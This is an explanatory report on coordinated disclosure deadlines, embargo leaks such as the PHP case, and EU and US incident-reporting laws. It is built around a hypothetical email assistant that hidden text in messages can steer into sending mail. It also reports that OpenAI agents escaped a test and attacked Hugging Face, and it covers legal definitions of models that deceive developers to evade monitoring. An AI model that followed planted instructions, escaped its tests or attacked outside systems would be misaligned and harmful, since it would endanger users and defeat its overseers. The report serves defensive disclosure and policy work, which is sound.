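Before choosing its schedule, Project Zero consulted the vendors to which it reports the most vulnerabilities. They feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers, and warned that vendors with no hope of meeting a harsh deadline might stop trying. Project Zero's staged reduction to 30 days is meant to address both concerns. The vendors also warned that a harsh deadline could make them fix Project Zero's findings before more severe ones. The staged reduction does little about this, since any finder who sets a deadline can get its reports fixed ahead of those from finders who don't.

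Volunteers have more to lose from a 30-day patch deadline. In ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, the researcher Marcus Hutchins predicts that software maintainers "are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the flaws the team reported to them in 2026 in less than 30 days, and that the exception took 31.

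Anthropic's experience looks very different from Project Zero's. According to its public dashboard, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects by 2 November 2026 and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of those reports must have been recent, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without telling Anthropic. Project Zero also reports far fewer flaws, and only those with a serious, demonstrated effect. Volunteers who can evidently fix one important flaw in a month may not be able to fix dozens.

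Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many findings, and includes a suggested patch where it can. In *Patch the Planet*, its programme for securing open-source software, OpenAI has engineers review findings before maintainers see them. These measures save maintainers time, but somebody in the project still has to test and release each change.

PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, is a hard case for both short and long disclosure deadlines. On 11 August 2026, a researcher using an OpenAI model found a way to exploit a weakness in PHP's core. The fix required major changes and came out 71 days later, on 21 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws*. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem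 reveals bug was known two years ago*. A strict 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 10 September, before a patch existed. But 71 days may also have been too long, because Amazon detected attempts to exploit the PHP flaws before they were disclosed and could not tell how the attackers had learned of them, according to Mint's *PHP2Shell vulnerability*.

### OpenAI's open-ended approach and the PHP leak

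OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) left disclosure timelines "open-ended by default" because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to repair. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, dated 22 September 2025 and still online in July 2026, also commits to no strict timeline. OpenAI normally publishes with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without consent if attackers are using the flaw, the vendor cannot be reached or is unlikely to act, disclosure is essential to protect people or the public interest, or the law requires it.

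This suits a vendor with a difficult repair, but it gives a slow one no date to work towards. The PHP response led OpenAI to propose a fuller process in October 2026, for critical flaws that reach many products at once. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* describes five stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, build a fix and use AI models to look for ways round it.
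2. Organisations that need a head start, such as software distributors and hosting companies, prepare their defences.
3. The responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, providers and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Early access depends on how many people an organisation can protect, how long it needs and whether it can keep the information confidential. The maintainers make the final decision. The plan does not set the length of the embargo, and OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how long it should be.

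The PHP embargo failed in several ways within a day. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to spread on forums and social media, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). The PHP project brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 on 21 October. Calif, the security firm that had reported the flaws, then accidentally published a video of a working attack. At 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the scheduled release, the software firm Chainguard published ready-built packages containing the fix.

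One of the people who spread the news was a self-employed consultant, who later apologised. A contact, who had heard it from somebody else, had told the consultant there was no embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*. Chainguard did know about the embargo. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said attackers were already trying to use the flaws, a claim others involved dispute, and called the evidence needed to justify breaking an embargo a "grey area", as 24 Chasa's *Изкуственият интелект откри критичен пропуск в програмния език PHP* reports.

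The message that gives the warning should therefore also state the embargo's conditions: the date, the time zone and whom the recipient may tell. Security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol to specify who may be told. Red limits the information to the people addressed, while amber lets them share it with colleagues and clients who need it. The protocol isn't legally binding, as Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out, so the email company should also cover embargoes in its contract with the supplier.

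The notice should also state what would end the embargo early and who decides. The PHP team's public warning did the first part well. Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026) reports that the warning gave the release time and the severity of the flaws but no technical details, and said the fix might come sooner if details leaked or attacks began. If the recipients of the patch had also agreed on what counted as evidence of an attack and whom to call about it, Chainguard would have had less reason to decide alone.

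### What the same companies promise to people who report AI flaws

All these deadlines apply to vulnerabilities that the companies find in other people's software. They don't set when a researcher who finds a flaw in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini can publish it. Anthropic explicitly leaves reports from outside researchers to its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*.

| Company | Vulnerabilities it finds in other people's software | Flaws that outsiders find in its AI systems |
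|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Aims to publish after 30 or 45 days, even without a fix | The 30- and 45-day deadlines generally do not apply. Model responses are outside the main policy, jailbreaks go to other channels, and the best-paid jailbreak programme requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI | Sets no date, but may publish without consent if a vendor is unlikely to act | Promises a cooperative process and credit for technical vulnerabilities, and sends jailbreaks to separate channels |
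| Google | Project Zero publishes after 90 days, falling to 30 | Asks finders for reasonable notice before they publish, and from December 2026 publishes some rewarded reports itself |

Anthropic has the widest gap between its two texts. A maintainer who hears from Anthropic in January 2027 will know the publication date that day. Anthropic asks anyone who emails it about a jailbreak for enough detail to replicate it, but the 30-day rule doesn't give that person a publication date.

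OpenAI's outbound policy is less strict with others, so the difference is smaller. It still allows OpenAI to go public if a vendor "has not acted with appropriate diligence", a remedy that OpenAI's own critics would like to have. A researcher whose jailbreak report to OpenAI gets no answer has the same complaint, but can't rely on the policy, which expressly gives no rights to anyone. OpenAI also says it generally won't take part in other companies' bug bounties, whose terms can restrict publication, as the terms of its own biological jailbreak campaign do.

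Google's terms for incoming reports give finders the most freedom over when to publish. Google promises to fix vulnerabilities within a sensible time and asks only for reasonable advance notice of publication. Under a new policy, it automatically publishes reports that earn $10,000 or more, except those from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products. The announcement does not mention the separate AI programme, so finders should not assume that Google will publish a prompt injection report that earns that much.

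The 30-day wait starts when Google fixes the flaw, while Project Zero's starts when the vendor receives the report. The difference matters for AI because the wait might never start for a flaw that Google only mitigates. Project Zero has just stopped using "fixed" to set its dates, partly because it and vendors kept arguing over whether a flaw was fixed. Such arguments would be even harder to settle for a language model.

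The companies have a reason to treat the two kinds of flaw differently. A software vendor can often write a patch in a month, but nobody can promise that a model will resist a jailbreak by then, and a strict 30-day rule could make attacks public while they still work. That justifies a longer period or publishing fewer details, but not leaving the finder without a date.

### Publishing an AI flaw that has no full fix

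If the email company waited for a model that never follows hidden instructions, it might never publish. Meanwhile, other people would probably find the same trick, and operators wouldn't know to protect their customers by removing one permission, which takes minutes. Buyers comparing email assistants also couldn't tell that a risk remains.

The main argument against publishing is that text is easy to reuse. Someone can copy a crafted message into an email without understanding it, whereas a software advisory usually leaves an attacker with some work to do, even if AI has made that work much quicker. If the supplier can't act quickly and operators have no useful defence, publication mostly helps attackers.

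The decision should therefore depend on whether anyone besides the attackers can use the information. Many people can act on a report of the crafted message. Operators can require approval before sending, and customers can check their sent mail. If the report describes a universal jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon, almost nobody except the developer can do anything about it, and the harm may fall on people who have never used the product.

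Software has a precedent for publishing flaws when many users have no patch. When PHP's flaws became public, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that were no longer supported. The project still published the flaws because those sites could upgrade, block hostile traffic or go offline. The US National Security Agency recommended going offline if an immediate update was impossible.

Between silence and full publication there are several middle courses, which a company can combine.

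- Announce only that a report exists. In a trial that Willis (2025) introduced, Project Zero named the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline within about a week of reporting. This puts pressure on the vendor without describing the flaw, but it doesn't tell customers what to do.
- Publish the defence first. After the October release, the PHP project advised users to switch off one session setting and held the full advisory on a related flaw, CVE-2026-115560, until its next release, as its *News Archive* (2026) records. The email company could likewise tell customers to require approval before the assistant sends anything.
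- Publish the type of attack without a working example. "Hidden text in a calendar invitation can make an assistant send mail" is enough for another company to test its own product.
- Delay the details until a fixed date. Operators get time to act, and the finder knows when the wait will end.
- Tell operators before the public. They can protect many customers at once, but every additional recipient might leak the news.

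Deploying a defence can reveal the flaw it protects against. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that attackers can test which requests a new filter blocks and infer what it detects. Fastly sells such filters and was criticising another vendor for deploying one early, but the technical point is sound. It applies to a filter that recognises particular wording in an email, though it hardly applies to an approval step, which reveals only that the assistant used to send mail without asking. A company can therefore often announce a change of permissions immediately while keeping its filters confidential.

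Partial disclosure is harder for jailbreaks, because a short description of the technique may be all an attacker needs. The finder of a severe jailbreak can publish the kinds of request that got through, the success rate and the developer's response, but leave out the method and the dangerous output. Readers then have to take more on trust, though an independent tester such as AISI could confirm the result privately.

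### When one flaw affects many vendors

The crafted message may work on several suppliers' models. If the researcher tells one supplier and that supplier publishes first, customers of the others are exposed. Somebody has to contact all the affected suppliers and get them to agree on a publication date. The FLARE-AI form can deliver one report to many recipients, but this doesn't commit them to a common embargo.

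Telling more organisations before publication makes a leak more likely. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five organisations, 39% with 50 and 63% with 100. The coordinator should start with the organisations that can protect the most people and need the longest to prepare. Operators that can act quickly, for example by removing a permission in ten minutes, don't need three weeks' notice and can be told later.

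Anthropic has a clause for findings that reflect a pattern across many projects, under which it aims to give every maintainer the information and support they need before publication. This is the right aim for a prompt injection that works on many models, but the clause covers only what Anthropic itself discovers in other people's software. Anthropic has also relaxed the secrecy of Project Glasswing, in which partner organisations use its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities. Quartz (2026) reports that partners previously had to keep findings inside the programme. Since May 2026 they may share them with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public if they follow responsible disclosure standards.

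A small company shouldn't try to coordinate a dozen AI developers by itself. It has three possible routes, and they suit different problems.

The coordination centre CERT/CC is the best choice when a flaw affects several vendors' products or one of the vendors doesn't respond. It runs the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), where a finder, a coordinator and the affected vendors can discuss a case privately. CISA uses VINCE as its main tool for coordinated disclosure, according to Mondaq. CERT/CC can find the right contacts and propose a publication date, but it can't make a developer accept that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

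Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. A warning about a universal jailbreak could therefore spread quickly among the companies able to block it. The email company isn't a member and would depend on its supplier to pass the warning on. Sharing among developers also doesn't settle when the finder should publish, and it doesn't reach the thousands of operators that build on the developers' models.

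The White House created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found by AI, under Executive Order 14409. The US Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage it, and companies take part voluntarily. Gold Eagle collects and checks reports, removes duplicates and helps decide which vulnerabilities need urgent repair. It then discloses the vulnerabilities through VINCE. According to Mondaq, it doesn't replace existing disclosure programmes or the reporting of active incidents. CISA tells finders to keep using VINCE for traditional disclosure.

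Gold Eagle is called an "AI clearinghouse", a name that could easily mislead someone with a flaw in an AI system to report. It would suit a company whose AI agent had found hundreds of bugs in ordinary software. CERT/CC is a better place to report the researcher's crafted message, because a person found it and its cause lies at least partly in a model. A company that does share findings through Gold Eagle should first ask its lawyer about liability, because the main legal protection for such sharing comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it.

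### A publication plan for the email assistant

If the logs show no sign of exploitation, the company and the supplier could work to these dates, counted from the report on 4 November:

| Date | Who hears | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November (day 1) | Supplier | The full message, the test results and the proposed dates |
| 6 November (day 2) | Customers | The assistant now asks before sending, because hidden text in an email could misuse it |
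| By 11 November (day 7) | The supplier's other operators whose products can send data out, and CERT/CC if other suppliers' models also follow the message | The type of attack, a test to run and the permission to remove, under embargo |
| 4 December (day 30) | Everyone | An advisory with a CVE identifier, the dates of exposure, the defence and the remaining risk, but not the message |
| 3 January (day 60) | Everyone | The researcher's full account, including the message if the researcher wishes |

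Thirty days is enough for the advisory because the main defence is a change of permissions, which operators can make without waiting for a new model. The full account comes a month later because some operators are slower and anyone can copy the message. If the deadline depended on the model resisting every wording of the message, the supplier could postpone it indefinitely.

The supplier has to contact the other operators, since only it knows who they are. To keep the embargoed group small, it should first tell those whose products can send data out, then tell the rest when the advisory appears. If the supplier hasn't replied by 20 November, 15 days after hearing of the flaw, the email company should ask CERT/CC to step in.

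If the supplier wants more time, the email company and the researcher could agree to one 14-day extension, to 17 January, provided the supplier says what it will change by then and which operators the change will protect. The model's continued vulnerability isn't a sufficient reason for an extension, because the model may still be just as vulnerable in two weeks.

Some events should bring the dates forward. If the logs show that attackers have used the flaw, the company tells the victims at once and publishes the advisory by 11 November, still without the message. If the message leaks, secrecy no longer protects anyone, and the company should publish the advisory the same day. If only a rumour leaks, the company can confirm that a flaw exists, repeat the advice on permissions and keep to the planned date for the details. The company, the supplier and the researcher should each name one person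 who can agree to such a change at short notice.

The disclosure policy should give finders a date in advance. The company can do this even though it promises no date for a repair:

> You may publish your finding 60 days after you report it, whether or not we have fixed the flaw. Please tell us a week beforehand and leave out other people's data. We may ask you once to wait up to 14 more days, and we will explain why. If attackers are already using the flaw, we will work with you to publish a warning sooner.

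The promise binds only the email company, so the policy should add that a supplier's terms may differ. It should also make an exception for jailbreaks that give detailed help with weapons or cyberattacks. After 60 days the finder could publish the general result and the supplier's response, but the company should ask the finder to withhold the working prompt while it still works on a model people can use.

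## Reports owed to authorities

The email company set its own publication dates, but laws in Europe and the United States set deadlines for reporting attacks and serious incidents to public authorities. The shortest deadline is 24 hours. A company must meet these deadlines even if it has no fix yet or has agreed to an embargo.

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) applies to hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, more than a year before its main product rules, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The duties also cover products put on sale before the main rules apply, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

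The EU's AI Act also requires serious incident reports from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants (Article 73), and from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models (Article 55). Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets fixed deadlines for this. Developers may sign the code to show that they comply with the Act.

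Two American states regulate developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York has the RAISE Act, which the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* rewrote. The governor signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

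Two broader EU laws can apply to the same events. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, and the NIS2 directive covers cyber security at organisations such as energy firms and cloud providers.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, exploited vulnerability | Manufacturer | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a vulnerability in the product | National computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, through one platform | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Yes |
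| Cyber Resilience Act, severe incident | Manufacturer | An incident that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could introduce malicious code | The same | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month of the notification | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk AI system | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Formally yes, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
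| Code of practice | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | The same harms, or a serious cyber security breach, if the model was involved | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cyber security breach, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Yes |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | "Critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes |
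| RAISE Act | Frontier developer | The same | New office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if danger is imminent | No, from 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR | Controller, the organisation that decides how to use the data | Breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Data protection authority | 72 hours | Yes |
| NIS2 | Essential and important organisations, mostly medium-sized or larger | Significant incident | National CSIRT or other authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report within a month | Yes, through national laws |

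### Different triggers for similar events

An actively exploited vulnerability, a severe incident and a serious AI incident can each occur without the others.

- A stranger uses the crafted message to steal a customer's mail. This is an actively exploited vulnerability.
- An attacker breaks into the email company's development systems and adds malicious code to an update. This is a severe incident, even if the assistant itself had no vulnerability.
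- An AI system that ranks emergency calls gives a heart attack low priority, and the patient dies. This is a serious AI incident with no attacker.

The researcher's report triggers none of these duties. The Cyber Resilience Act does not require notification of vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing, although anyone may report one voluntarily.

The boundary between the Act's two triggers is less clear. Its introductory text describes severe incidents as attacks on the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance. But Article 14, which is binding, is broad enough to include the theft of mail through a finished product. The email company should report such a theft as an exploited vulnerability and ask its CSIRT whether it must also report a severe incident. CSIRTs must provide a helpdesk for such questions.

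The American trigger is much narrower. Under SB 53, a critical safety incident is one of four things:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and death or injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
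4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

If someone steals a frontier model's weights and nobody is hurt, SB 53 may not require a report, but the European code could require one within five days.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow the American definition may be. About 700 agents escaped a test and attacked the company over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). OpenAI also told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These events would meet the third definition only if someone died or was injured. The fourth might apply if the agents had deceived OpenAI.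 The attorney general sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Neither news report mentions a claim that OpenAI failed to report an incident under SB 53.

### When the clock starts

Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* warns that a customer complaint or media report about an attack can start the 24-hour reporting period under the Cyber Resilience Act. A vague complaint may fall short of "reliable evidence", but the company cannot wait until it has finished investigating to report. The period runs through nights and weekends, so staff who answer customers need to know that a complaint can start it.

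California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, while New York's 72-hour period begins as soon as the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If a developer reaches that point on day 1 and confirms the incident on day 10, New York's report is due on day 4. If "discovering" means confirming, California's is due on day 25. The deadlines can therefore be further apart than *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) suggests by comparing 72 hours with 15 days.

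Summaries of these laws can also mislead a company about whether it has to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the 15-day reporting duty as applying to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, but the statute applies it to every frontier developer. New York's duty is equally broad, but only large developers face its penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

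### Whether Article 73 already applies

Article 73 of the AI Act formally took effect on 2 August 2026. The amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept that date but postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

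Until then, Article 73 arguably applies to no systems. Before lawmakers formally adopted the change, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the duties to be delayed. Most systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, so some may not come under Article 73 for years.

An ordinary email assistant is not high-risk. It could become so if a customer used it to sort job applications, so the company should either forbid that use or prepare for the extra duties.

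### Whether a hosted assistant counts as a product

The Cyber Resilience Act covers a product and any remote processing the product needs, if the manufacturer developed that processing or had it developed on its behalf. For example, a phone app is a product, and the company's own server behind it counts as part of that product, but a cloud service that another firm developed independently does not.

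An assistant that customers use only through a website probably falls outside the Act. The Act refers to NIS2 for software sold as a hosted service, but NIS2 mostly exempts small companies. A small firm with only a web app may therefore owe no report under either law, though the GDPR still applies.

The email company sells a phone app as well as a web app, so it should assume that the Cyber Resilience Act covers the assistant. It should report an attack even if every victim used the web app, because the same server runs both. The supplier's hosted model is probably outside the Act, but a model that customers download and run themselves could count as software sold in the EU. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) explains that organisations acting as "stewards" of free and open-source software also have to report, to the extent that they are involved in developing it.

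### Separate reports from developers, operators and customers

The email company is a manufacturer under the Cyber Resilience Act, because it sells the assistant under its own name, and a provider under the AI Act. A business whose staff use the assistant is a deployer under the AI Act. If a deployer finds a serious incident in a high-risk system, it must inform the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority.

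One attack can therefore require several reports, and none of them replaces the others. The email company reports on its product. The supplier may have to report on its model under the code of practice, with updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that. If the supplier has not signed the code, Article 55 still applies to a model with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold, so a supplier may have to report on a model in Europe but not in California.

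Business customers may have their own reporting deadlines. If a customer is the controller of the stolen mail under the GDPR, the email company must tell the customer without undue delay, and the customer then reports to the data protection authority. American customers that run critical infrastructure may also have to report substantial incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 under a federal rule. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* reported that CISA expected to publish the final rule that month and that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. The email company should ask its business customers what they need from it and how quickly.

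The recipient can also depend on who built the model. Under the Digital Omnibus, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it usually reports serious incidents to the AI Office. A company building on someone else's model normally reports to a national authority.

### Telling an authority during an embargo

An embargo is a private agreement and cannot override the 24-hour reporting deadline in the Cyber Resilience Act, so every embargo should permit reports that the law requires.

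The first two reports need little detail and do not have to include a working attack. In the early warning, the manufacturer reports that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability and, if it knows, lists the EU countries where the product is available. In the 72-hour notification, it describes the general nature of the vulnerability and the attack, and the steps that it or its users can take.

The final report is harder to reconcile with an embargo when the flaw is in an AI system. The report has to describe the vulnerability, its severity and its effects, and is due 14 days after a "corrective or mitigating measure" becomes available. For ordinary software, that measure is usually a patch. For the email assistant, disabling its ability to send email probably counts as mitigation, so the report may be due while the model still follows hidden instructions when used in other companies' products.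 The company should mark its reports as sensitive and omit the message itself unless the authority asks for it.

The CSIRT that receives a report normally passes it on at once to its counterparts in every EU country where the product is available. In exceptional circumstances it may wait, for example during coordinated disclosure or when a mitigation is due soon. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* web page, more detailed rules on these delays date from 11 December 2025. The delays apply only to sharing between authorities, so the manufacturer still has to report on time.

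The duty to inform users may make an embargo harder to keep than the duty to inform authorities does. After learning of an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident, the manufacturer has to tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, what they can do to protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too long, the CSIRTs may tell users themselves. The email company can meet this duty by explaining that the assistant now asks before sending, without publishing the message.

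Researchers should know about these duties before they report anything. The disclosure policy could include the following:

> The law may require us to tell public authorities about a flaw before we have fixed it. We will send them only the detail they need, and we will not give them your name without your permission unless the law requires it.

### Who sees the reports, and the risk of a leak

ENISA normally sees a report under the Cyber Resilience Act at the same time as the CSIRT that first receives it. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when wider sharing would create an imminent high risk, ENISA receives only a summary. CSIRTs also give national market surveillance authorities the information those authorities need. Once a fix or mitigation is available and the manufacturer agrees, ENISA adds the publicly known vulnerability to a European database.

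California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. New York's office may pass reports to other government bodies. Both states exempt the reports from public records requests.

Critics object that a central store of unfixed flaws is an attractive target. *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure*, from cyberresilienceact.eu, describes the EU's platform as a constantly updated registry of the most dangerous unfixed weaknesses in products across Europe. More than 50 security experts raised the same concern about the draft law in an open letter of October 2023, and feared that governments might use the reports for spying.

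Leaks are a serious concern because so many bodies can receive a report. A report on a product sold throughout the EU can reach 27 national CSIRTs and ENISA. If each body independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 25%.

The EU replies partly by pointing to the platform's safeguards. ENISA has to protect the platform, report any breach of it to the CSIRTs and the Commission, and share information about flaws without a fix or mitigation only with those who need it. The reporting duty also covers only vulnerabilities that attackers already exploit, so they are no longer fully secret, and an early warning may help other countries find victims.

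That is a good reason to require a warning, but it does little to justify collecting working attacks. A vulnerability known to one criminal group becomes far more dangerous when every group has it. This is especially true of prompt injection, because a crafted message is easy to reuse. Short reports therefore give the authorities most of the benefit and reveal less if they are stolen.

### What the email company has to report

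Suppose the assistant is on sale in the EU and California. If the log search finds only the researcher's tests, the company does not have to file any of the reports in the table. The 45 days without logs do not change this, because missing records are not evidence of an attack. If a customer later comes forward with a stolen message from September, the reporting period may start that day.

If the search finds theft, the company becomes aware of it at 13:00 on 4 November and faces these deadlines:

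| Deadline | Report |
|---|---|
| 5 November, 13:00 | Early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 7 November, 13:00 | Full notification under the same Act, and a GDPR report for any mail of which the company is the controller |
| 18 November | Final report on the vulnerability, 14 days after the company switched off sending |
| 4 December | Notices to affected Californians, if the stolen mail contained data that the state's breach law protects |
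| 7 December at the latest | Final report on a severe incident, if the CSIRT treats the theft as one |

The company sends its reports under the Cyber Resilience Act through the CSIRT of the EU country where it mainly makes its cyber security decisions. If it has no base in the EU, it uses the CSIRT of the country where its authorised representative is, or failing that, its importer, then its distributor, then most of its users. The company should identify the right CSIRT in advance and name the person who will file the reports. Authorities may not fine a small enterprise for missing the Act's 24-hour deadline, but they may fine it for missing the later ones.

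The company can add details to its GDPR report later, so it should file the report even though the overnight search has probably changed the number of victims. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so the company's lawyer should check the current limit when updating the plan.

California's frontier law does not apply to the email company, because it has not trained a frontier model, but the state's data breach law may. That law covers unencrypted data such as a name together with a Social Security number or medical information, which people often send by email. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days to notify affected residents. They must also inform the attorney general if they notify more than 500 Californians.

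Whether the supplier must report the theft depends on facts it may not have. Stolen mail is not a critical safety incident under SB 53 unless it leads to one of the four listed outcomes. Under the European code, the supplier would have to decide whether the theft was a serious cyber security breach involving its model. If it was, the supplier would have five days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. The email company should therefore send the supplier the number of victims and the evidence that the model was involved as soon as this information is available.

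## How AI companies' policies and conduct compare with software security

Most companies that sell AI have published far less than the email company, which now has a disclosure policy, a publication plan and a list of authorities to inform. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI. They found that 36% gave outsiders no way to report a vulnerability and only 18% mentioned AI flaws.

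In 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic got into other people's systems without permission. The dates when the owners of those systems found out are better evidence of how AI companies behave when something goes wrong than their policies, which show only what the companies promise.

### What 264 AI companies publish

The study comes from the University of Edinburgh. Piao and colleagues identified companies from product lists kept by the market analyst Gartner, which cover nine kinds of AI product, from language models to coding assistants. They looked for policies in security.txt files, bounty platforms, search engines and the companies' own websites, and read the versions available up to August 2025.

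Of 264 companies examined, 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% had a disclosure policy but offered no payment, and 8% gave only an email address or similar contact with a few lines of text. No reporting channel was found at the other 96. A few of them may have one, but a researcher with a flaw to report would probably miss it too.

The study cites a market research firm's estimate that 72% of Fortune 100 companies run bug bounties. Among AI companies, the figure is 40%. A larger share of AI companies, 64%, have some kind of reporting channel, but that includes companies that offer only an email address. Even the bounty comparison is not quite fair, because many AI companies are young and small, while the Fortune 100 are the largest companies in the United States. The study has no figures for ordinary software companies of the same age and size, so it can't show how much of the gap has to do with AI.

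Only 8% of companies that provide models had no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell data science and machine learning platforms, which outsiders may find harder to reach and attack. The email company can therefore expect its supplier to have a policy, but the maker of a connected tool may well have none.

Piao and colleagues then split the 168 documents they found into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. The table compares the policies that mention AI with the rest.

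| Element | Policies that mention AI | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Contact for reports | 100% | 100% |
| Products in scope | 88% | 49% |
| Flaws that do not qualify | 79% | 41% |
| Safe harbour | 67% | 18% |
| Commitments on response | 65% | 31% |
| Rules on disclosure | 56% | 50% |

Policies that mention AI probably offer a safe harbour more often because companies with well-developed policies are also more likely to have addressed AI, and because the right-hand column includes entries that are only an email address. Adding a paragraph about AI would not by itself create a safe harbour. Even among policies that mention AI, a third offer no legal protection and almost half have no rules on disclosure, so a finder may not know whether or when they can publish.

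Only 6% of the companies covered all 15 elements, and nearly 40% covered fewer than six. Policies that require finders to obey the law often don't name a specific one. Among policies that don't mention AI, only 9% refer to a particular law, and many of the others ask for compliance with "all applicable laws and regulations". That wording gives the company some protection but doesn't help a researcher work out whether a test is legal.

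### Which AI flaws the policies name

Forty-eight companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities. The study counted how often their policies put each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

| Flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Getting round authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
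| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are so small that the acceptance rate would double from 14% to 29% if one company changed its position on hallucinations. The overall pattern still matches the largest companies' rules, which cover data leaks but exclude most content problems.

Policies mention prompt injection only 14 times, and at most ten of the 264 companies, or about 4%, expressly accept reports of it. A researcher with a crafted message like the one in the email case usually couldn't tell from the policy whether the company would accept a report. Companies may still act on such reports. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy did not mention AI. On HackerOne and Bugcrowd, researchers can choose an AI category on the report form even when the company has never decided whether it wants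 such reports.

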